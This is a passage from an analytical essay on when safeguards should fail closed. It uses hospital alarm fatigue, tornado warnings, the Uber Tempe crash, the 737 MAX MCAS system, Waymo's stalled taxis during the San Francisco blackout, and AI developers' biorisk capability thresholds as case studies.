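where *b* is the chance of an arrest in a given hour, *s* is the share of arrests that the detector recognises and *f* is the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an arrest. Over the month, the detector would catch about 17 arrests and raise about 480 false alarms, so only 3.4% of its alarms would be true.

Recognising every arrest would hardly change that figure. For half its alarms to be true, the detector could give only one false alarm in about 2,900 hours, or four months of continuous monitoring for one patient. The same arithmetic applies to any search for rare events, including tornado warnings and filters that screen biology questions put to an AI model.

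An alarm limit can be reasonable even if most of its alarms are false. If 3.4% of alarms are true, answering every alarm is worthwhile if a missed arrest is more than about 29 times as bad as a wasted visit. In that case, the limit is too strict only if the false alarms do other harm, for example by making nurses slower to respond.

Suppose a strict limit detects 99% of arrests, but nurses answer only 80% of those alarms in time. About 79% of patients who have an arrest then get prompt help. If a looser limit detects 95% and nurses answer 90% of those alarms in time, about 86% get prompt help. But if nurses answer only 82% in time under the looser limit, about 78% do, and the strict limit is slightly better. The choice therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce the share of real alarms that nurses answer in time.

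### A month of alarms in San Francisco

The monitors on 77 beds at UCSF produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of the six types UCSF considered most important. They checked each alarm against the recorded heart signals and, where possible, blood pressure and medical records, and judged 88.8% false.

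| Alarm | Number reviewed | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast abnormal beats) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (abnormal beats at a moderate rate) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (slow abnormal beats) | 1,260 | 97% |

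One patient with unusually weak heart signals accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Other studies give very different figures. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false alarm rates of 86% to 99.5%, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study that classed 70.8% of alarms as valid and only 15.3% as false. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because an alarm can correctly report a change that needs no treatment. At UCSF, 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia were true, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of those 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

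Many of the false alarms came from poor use of information that the monitors already had. Each monitor recorded the heart's electrical signal from seven angles, called leads. Movement such as brushing teeth can distort six of them and leave the seventh clear. In 91% of the false alarms for asystole, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead, so software that checked all seven could have prevented most of these false alarms without relaxing any limit. This resembles voting between sensors, except that one clear signal should be enough to override the others.

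Some alarms were also obsolete. In the late 1960s, doctors thought that isolated extra heartbeats could lead to a fatal rhythm, so manufacturers programmed monitors to report them and nurses gave drugs to suppress them. In a trial published in 1989, more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. Doctors stopped treating the extra beats, but in one month of 2013 the UCSF monitors still reported them about 855,000 times. These reports made up a third of all alarms, though UCSF had set them to be silent.

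### Do false alarms slow nurses down?

Christopher Bonafide, a paediatrician at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and his colleagues filmed nurses at work. Their first study, *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin et al., 2015), found that nurses responded more slowly to alarms when they had recently heard more that needed no action.

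A larger study by Bonafide's group in 2017 did not confirm this. The researchers analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses caring for 100 children, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time.

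The nurses seemed to judge which alarms were urgent. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes. If a child had already had an alarm that needed action, they responded in 5.5 minutes, compared with 10.7 minutes otherwise. A slow average response is therefore weak evidence of danger, because nurses may be correctly putting other work first.

Nurses with more patients also responded more slowly, taking 10.6 minutes with more than two patients and 3.5 with one. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that nurses often look after several monitored patients and must choose between simultaneous alarms. False alarms can therefore delay help even if nurses take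 every alarm seriously.

Bonafide's group suggested that years of exposure to alarms might matter more than exposure in the previous two hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the others. This fits the suggestion, but experienced nurses may also be better at recognising harmless alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital in early 2024, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The survey was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and it relied on nurses' own reports.

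The evidence on deaths comes mainly from investigations of individual cases. In 2010, a patient at a prominent US hospital had a cardiac arrest after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Bonafide and colleagues add that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms.

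Such cases make it very likely that ignored alarms have killed patients. They can't show whether looser limits would save lives overall, because investigators review alarms after deaths but seldom after rescues. Staff may also not count a death as an alarm problem if the hospital had relaxed a limit and no alarm sounded.

### False alarms about tornadoes

Tornado warnings provide another test, because about three quarters of them in the United States are false alarms and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, other things being equal.

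They estimated that if forecasters issued fewer warnings, the benefit of fewer false alarms and the harm of more missed tornadoes would roughly cancel out, so they did not conclude that forecasters should do so. One would expect this result if the warning threshold were already close to the best one.

Casualty figures don't show how people responded to warnings, so Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people soon after tornado warnings in their counties. In their statistical model, a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's share of false alarms was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. But people in counties with higher shares did not report noticing more false alarms. Nearly two thirds of respondents rated false alarms as very rare, although more than half of the warnings in most areas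 were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could cause distrust if people don't notice them, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

In surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, which would make the measured share unreliable and any real effect harder to detect.

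Other obstacles can matter more than distrust. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The interviews could not include anyone who ignored the warnings and died, but they show that even a trusted warning does little for people who cannot reach safety.

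US forecasters have nevertheless acted on the concern about false alarms. Lim and colleagues report that since 2012 the share of false alarms has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes detected in advance and the length of notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, who had no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011. Almost 80% of warnings there were false. The research does not support the forecaster's certainty. The research also applies only loosely to hospitals, because nurses hear far more alarms than the public hears tornado warnings and have a professional duty to respond.

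### Relaxing the limits

Hospitals can reduce false alarms by widening the limits, delaying alarms by a few seconds, or adjusting the settings for each patient. Short delays look promising because many readings return to normal by themselves. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%, but it applied the longer delay to old recordings and had no data on what happened to the patients.

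The right alarm delay depends on how dangerous the condition is. One UCSF unit monitored a part of the heart signal that can reveal a shortage of blood to the heart. The usual criterion for a shortage is a change lasting at least a minute. Only 9% of the unit's 6,196 alarms for this signal lasted that long, so a one-minute delay would have removed the other 91%. For ventricular tachycardia, even a 30-second delay would be dangerous, because all 12 episodes that lasted that long were life-threatening. A 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for this rhythm and still warned staff of all 12 episodes.

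Researchers can also choose alarm limits by studying the normal range of patients' readings. One group recommended an upper heart-rate limit of 130 to 135 beats per minute after examining 317 patients who had suffered no harm in hospital. Because none of these patients had an emergency, researchers can use their readings to estimate how many false alarms a limit would cause, but not how many emergencies it would miss.

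UCSF silenced two types of alarm based on its own results, including the one for accelerated ventricular rhythm. None of the 4,361 alarms of that type had coincided with an emergency call for resuscitation, and guidelines recommended no treatment for the rhythm. This change had good evidence behind it but removed only about 1% of the audible alarms. Another hospital gave the same rhythm its loudest alarm so that nurses would look at each episode as it happened.

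Adjusting the settings for each patient could remove many more alarms, but busy staff often don't do it. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor could prompt them. If a patient's heart rate averages 135, it would prompt staff to raise the limit, and if the rate later falls to 90, it would prompt them to restore the original limit. The second prompt is important because a limit relaxed for good reason can become dangerous when the patient's condition changes.

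Training helps somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before a hospital introduced a manual and 46.9% afterward. In more than half of cases, they still responded late, or silenced, ignored or switched off the alarm without finding its cause.

A trial can easily measure a fall in the number of alarms, but it would have to be enormous to detect a small increase in deaths. At UCSF, 7.6% of the patients died in hospital. If looser limits caused one extra death per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 1.1 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. The five UCSF units, which treated 461 patients in a month, would take about 400 years to recruit both groups.

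Reviewing individual cases is more practical, but small studies still leave considerable doubt. If reviewers found that looser limits had harmed none of 461 patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1 in 150, by the rule of three. When Drew and colleagues published their study, they were completing a randomised trial of a 20-second delay combined with a lower oxygen limit. Such a trial can show whether alarms fall substantially without obvious harm, but it would have to be very large to rule out rare deaths.

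Hospitals can partly get around this by replaying recorded readings, as CERN did with its beam losses. A replay shows which past emergencies a looser limit would have missed or reported late. The main reason for relaxing the limits is to help nurses respond faster by reducing the number of alarms, but a replay can't show whether they would.

### How false alarms removed a safeguard in Tempe

People who disable a safeguard that gives false alarms every day get immediate relief, but they may never see the resulting harm because the danger may not arise for years. Hospital staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient or switch them off permanently. If a strict limit detects 99% of arrests but staff have turned the alarm off for one patient in ten, it detects only about 89% of arrests overall. A looser limit that detects 95% would catch more if staff left its alarm on.

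Designers can also build this weakness into a machine. In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system delayed braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

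The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay in braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

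When the second ended, the system calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Braking for that second at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have slowed the car by about 16 mph. But the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would have slowed by only about 6 mph. Both limits prevented violent manoeuvres, which can be dangerous when there is nothing in the road.

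Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB judged her distraction the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. It criticised Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, so little protection remained if the operator looked away.

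After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision, and made Volvo's safety features available again. It also made the software keep its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object.

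## The 737 MAX and the San Francisco blackout: when the protective action is dangerous

Fail-closed design can do harm when the restrictive state is itself dangerous. A shuttle launch or a drug trial can wait, but an aircraft cannot pause in mid-air, and a car stopped in a junction blocks traffic. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down to guard against a stall, and false sensor readings triggered it before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights to ask remote staff for confirmation, and stalled cars blocked fire crews and an ambulance. In both cases the safeguard largely did what its designers intended.

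### Denying access and denying control

Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, questions the rule that computers should refuse access unless someone has granted it. He reconstructs the reasoning behind it:

- Refused access is a safe state.
- If access depends on explicit permission, a user who asks for it and doesn't get it remains in that state.
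- The system therefore fails safely.

The first premise tacitly assumes that people use the system to obtain information. Suppose Alice can read some files and asks to read more. If the system refuses, whether by design or because of a fault, she can still read everything she could read before. But when software controls a physical object, the object keeps moving while the user is locked out. Massacci calls this condition "deny control" and asks whether anyone can be sure it is safe. He notes that a US government catalogue of security measures tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but not how to choose.

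His example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. Attackers flooded its internet connection with traffic, which only stopped the heaters from contacting their remote server. The heaters rebooted to restore the connection. One reboot would have been harmless in a warm building, but rebooting could not restore the connection while the attack continued, so the heaters rebooted repeatedly until the heating shut down. Residents spent a week of the Finnish winter without heating before someone disconnected the system by hand and reconnected it behind a firewall.

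The line between information and control is less sharp than Massacci suggests. A doctor who can't open a patient's allergy record may have to prescribe without it, so refusing information can be dangerous too. The danger depends on whether the situation gets worse while access is refused. Massacci accepts that granting control can also be dangerous, for example if it lets a hijacker take over an aircraft, so he does not propose simply reversing the default.

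### How MCAS responded to a false reading

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was already high. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s near a stall. When the angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

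The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches. An earlier version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees and activated only if an acceleration sensor also gave a high reading. Boeing dropped the acceleration requirement when it extended MCAS to lower speeds.

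On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX with a newly fitted sensor that read 21 degrees too high. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and reached Jakarta safely. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft without knowing how the first had handled the problem. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

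The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then reminded pilots how to cut the power to the motor. In December 2018 it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines flight failed shortly after take-off. This crew did cut electric power to the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to move the stabiliser with its hand wheel. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

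According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, two short inputs from the pilots near the end of this flight moved the stabiliser slightly in the right direction. Seconds later, MCAS moved it more than six times as far the other way. Massacci describes this as software denying the pilots an override, which isn't quite right, because the pilots could still move the stabiliser but MCAS kept undoing their inputs.

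### What investigators concluded

Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in 2019, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the wrongly calibrated sensor and how the crew handled the aircraft. In their 2022 final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report covered the crew's performance too little. They also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

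Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. The Indonesian report found that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement without the false reading that would cause it, so the test pilots never faced the other warnings such a reading sets off, such as a shaking control column and disagreeing airspeeds. Boeing's estimate of a safety parameter, the pilots' reaction time, was uncalibrated.

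The fleet had a safe state, even though an aircraft in the air did not, because a parked aircraft harms nobody. China grounded its 737 MAXs the day after the second crash. A day later, the FAA still said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, and it grounded them the following day. The FAA was asking for evidence of danger, as NASA had before the Challenger launch.

### The redesign

The FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares the readings from the two sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. When they agree, it acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and its effect is limited so that the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

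Before the change, a high reading from one sensor was enough to move the stabiliser, and the crew had to work out that the reading was false. Now MCAS does nothing when the sensors disagree. This is failing open if MCAS is treated as a guard against stalls, because the aircraft flies on without it, but failing closed if MCAS is treated as a system that can push the nose down, because it loses that power when its information is doubtful. Deciding to "fail closed" therefore does not settle what the software should do, because the label depends on which action the designer considers dangerous.

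A rough calculation supports Boeing's choice. Suppose that in ten million flights an airliner comes close to a stall once, and each of its two sensors falsely reads high five times. With one sensor in use, MCAS acts wrongly five times for every time it acts correctly. If both sensors have to agree and they fail independently, a false activation occurs about once in 4 trillion flights. The drawback is that MCAS might not act in a real near-stall if a sensor has failed, but the two would coincide only about once in 10 trillion flights. The true rate is probably higher because a false warning can distract a crew into a stall.

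Sensors don't always fail independently, however. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same angle. The computers ignored the third, which was correct, and pushed the nose down until the crew intervened. The limit on how far MCAS can push the nose down protects the 737 MAX even when both of its sensors are wrong in the same way.

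Switching MCAS off is safe only if the aircraft flies acceptably without it. European regulators had the aircraft flight-tested with MCAS off before letting it return to service. They also got Boeing to commit to adding a third, calculated value for the angle of attack.

### Waymo's taxis in the dark

Driverless cars generally stop and request remote help in uncertain situations, the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

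According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, some traffic signals failed as early as noon, and the cars coped well for several hours. Waymo began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Each car waited for an answer, in some cases at the junction itself. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to clear the streets.

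Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The total counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars.

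A simple model shows how the same caution can work for a small fleet and jam a large one. Suppose each moving car needs confirmation every 20 minutes on average, and remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. A fleet of 200 cars sends 10 requests a minute and gets prompt answers. A fleet of 800 starts by sending 40, so a queue builds up. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once half the fleet is standing still. The other 400 cars then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can just manage, and each request takes 20 minutes to answer. For *N* cars, *a* requests per moving car per minute and *c* answers per minute,

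cars waiting = *N* − *c*/*a*,

if this is above zero. With 1,600 cars, 400 would still be moving and 1,200 would be waiting. Once the staff are fully occupied, every car added to the fleet is in effect another obstacle.

Waymo has not published its request rates, so these figures are only illustrative. The model also leaves out cars that block each other, which Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggests that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. He adds that poor handling of the queue can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

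### The effect on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes.

Firefighters at the substation fire had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. An ambulance sent at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown, and the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5:46 p.m., as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports.

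Emergency dispatchers were handling about 40% more calls than usual. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they also spent more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had a similar problem in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes got no effective response.

SFMTA acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut. It also believes its records miss many incidents because its staff were too busy to write them down. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo stopped accepting new passengers at once, but the cars already on the street still had to reach a depot or a parking space. Waymo's premises had also lost power.

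### When a stopped car is safe

A safe state has to be safe in the circumstances that trigger it. A Waymo taxi that waits two minutes at a junction on an ordinary evening delays a few drivers. But a blackout that makes the taxi stop by knocking out the traffic lights also slows traffic and brings fire engines and ambulances onto the streets. The cost-ratio rule should therefore use the harm a false alarm does when the trigger occurs. A designer who uses the harm on an average day will set the default for Waymo's cars too strictly.

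Engineers who classify automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should end up in after a failure. Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard of safety. If a car simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that depends on a human to take over.

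The protective state also has to be safe when many units enter it together. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, and a stopped taxi blocks each lane independently 1% of the time. An ambulance will find both lanes blocked once in 10,000 trips. If a common cause raises each lane's chance of being blocked to 20%, the ambulance will find both blocked once in 25 trips. A 20-fold rise in stopped taxis therefore produces a 400-fold rise in blocked streets. Testing one car, or a thousand cars on separate days, would not reveal this danger.

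Under the queue model, staff can keep up if the operator keeps the number of cars in an area below *c*/*a*, with *a* set to the highest request rate that an emergency could plausibly cause. SFMTA made a broadly similar request to the Commission, asking for emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address.

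In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman sides with the city and argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Smith points out that if a disaster also cut wireless communications, the cars could not get remote help.

### Alternatives to stopping

A system can keep running in a reduced form, as the 737 MAX now does when it flies without MCAS. A taxi might drive slowly out of the junction and park. The functions still in use must not depend on the missing information, and tests must show that the system is safe with only those functions. The taxi must also find somewhere to park without asking for confirmation again.

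A system can reach a safe state more easily before an emergency starts. Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 ahead of storms, after its cars had held up traffic in floods the week before. Pausing early works for hazards that someone can forecast, and each false forecast leaves passengers without service for a day.

Another option is to hand control to a person, but this works only if that person is free and understands the problem, and the controls work quickly enough. The Lion Air crews had not been told about MCAS, the Ethiopian crew could not turn the trim wheel, and Waymo's staff were busy. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but not when a blackout means hundreds need it at once. *Rethinking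 Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that robots that request help too readily can overwhelm the people supervising them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

California's new rules address part of this problem. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can close areas to driverless cars electronically. Companies must tell their fleets to leave such an area within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026,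 according to Digital Policy Alert. But a prompt answer to a fire crew does not help much if the car is blocked in, and three days later Waymo's cars were stuck in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*).

A company can also approve a small set of emergency actions in advance. Waymo's main change after the blackout was to add one such action. Staff can now mark a region as being without power, and cars there can cross dark junctions without requesting permission, as a Waymo manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. The approved action has to be safe across the whole region, and someone has to notice the emergency early and cancel the permission afterwards.

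The evidence that these crossings are safe is limited. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, without incident according to KQED. By the rule of three, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300 crossings, and remote staff may have confirmed some of the 7,000. Knowing how often staff told a car not to go would help show how many mistakes the checks prevented.

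Waymo's cars have also kept driving when they should have stopped. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May 2026 the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. In November the DMV banned them from California's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. The report doesn't connect these incidents with the changes Waymo made after the blackout, but they show why Waymo can't solve its problem simply by making its cars stop less often.

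## AI capability thresholds: acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

AI developers have to decide how closely to guard a new model before anyone knows how much it would help a person cause mass harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice obtain a biological weapon. It had not determined that the model needed these safeguards. OpenAI has since applied similar reasoning to biology and hacking. In most of these cases the strict default was extra protection around a released model, which is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the model. The harder disputes are about delays, which can make a developer lose its lead.

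### What developers are trying to estimate

The safety parameter is uplift, meaning how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success. If the chance is *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with it, the uplift is *p*₁/*p*₀. The harm also depends on how many people try:

extra attacks expected = number of attempts × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack over a decade, and a model makes each of them 2.5 times as likely to succeed. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance without the model, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.025. If each had a 1-in-100 chance, it rises from 1 to 2.5. The uplift is the same in both cases, but the model adds 100 times as many expected attacks in the second.

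The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 compares an attacker who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2023. If each new model raised an attacker's chance of success by half over its predecessor, no single increase would look alarming, but the fourth model would give about five times the original chance.

Nobody can measure this uplift directly, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and real attempts are too rare to analyze statistically. Developers instead test parts of the process by asking models specialist questions, giving them laboratory procedures to design, and having biosecurity experts probe them for dangerous help. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and it relies on a probabilistic model to connect them. Most experts it surveyed think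 hands-on laboratory skill is an important barrier, but some think others overstate it. Ho and Berg raise the same doubt about the tests behind the Opus 4 decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-4 threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes. Under the policy in force in 2025, a model needed the stricter safeguards if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough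 below it, as the company explained when it released Opus 4. Anyone who wanted looser safeguards therefore had to show that they were sufficient, just as NASA's contractors were supposed to show that a launch was safe.

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which are easy enough that any dangerous model should pass, so failing one is good evidence that a model is safe. It also uses rule-in tests, which are so hard that passing one is good evidence that a model is dangerous.

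Passing a rule-out test is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time, and the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. A failure lowers that probability to about 0.2%, while a pass raises it to only about 22%, so a model that passes is still probably harmless. But if treating a dangerous model as harmless is 99 times as bad as the opposite mistake, the cost-ratio rule requires strict safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1%, which includes a model that passes.

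### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

Anthropic's most direct evidence was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
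| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 scored within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

The trial's small size supports that caution. If the margins in the table are 95% intervals, the true uplift from Opus 4 could plausibly lie between about 1.6 and 5.4. If they are standard deviations among nine participants, the range is about 1.8 to 4.1. Both ranges include the 2.8 threshold. The measured uplift would have exceeded that threshold if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%.

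The upper line had a different flaw, since five times the control group's 25% is 125%, an impossible score. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* quotes this objection, along with the reply that Anthropic measures uplift in several ways and knows that this metric behaves oddly near its maximum. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible with this control group, so the trial could not have shown that a model was dangerous, even though it could have cleared one.

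Other results were mixed. Two virology tasks had a rule-out threshold of 50% and a rule-in threshold of 80%. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's specialists found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes.

Anthropic used judgment in applying the "cannot rule out" rule to Sonnet 4. The model scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, between the two lines, where Anthropic's procedure calls for more evaluation. Anthropic considered these scores alongside the planning trial and the specialists' findings, concluded that the model was below the threshold, and released it under the older ASL-2 safeguards.

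### Acting before the answer

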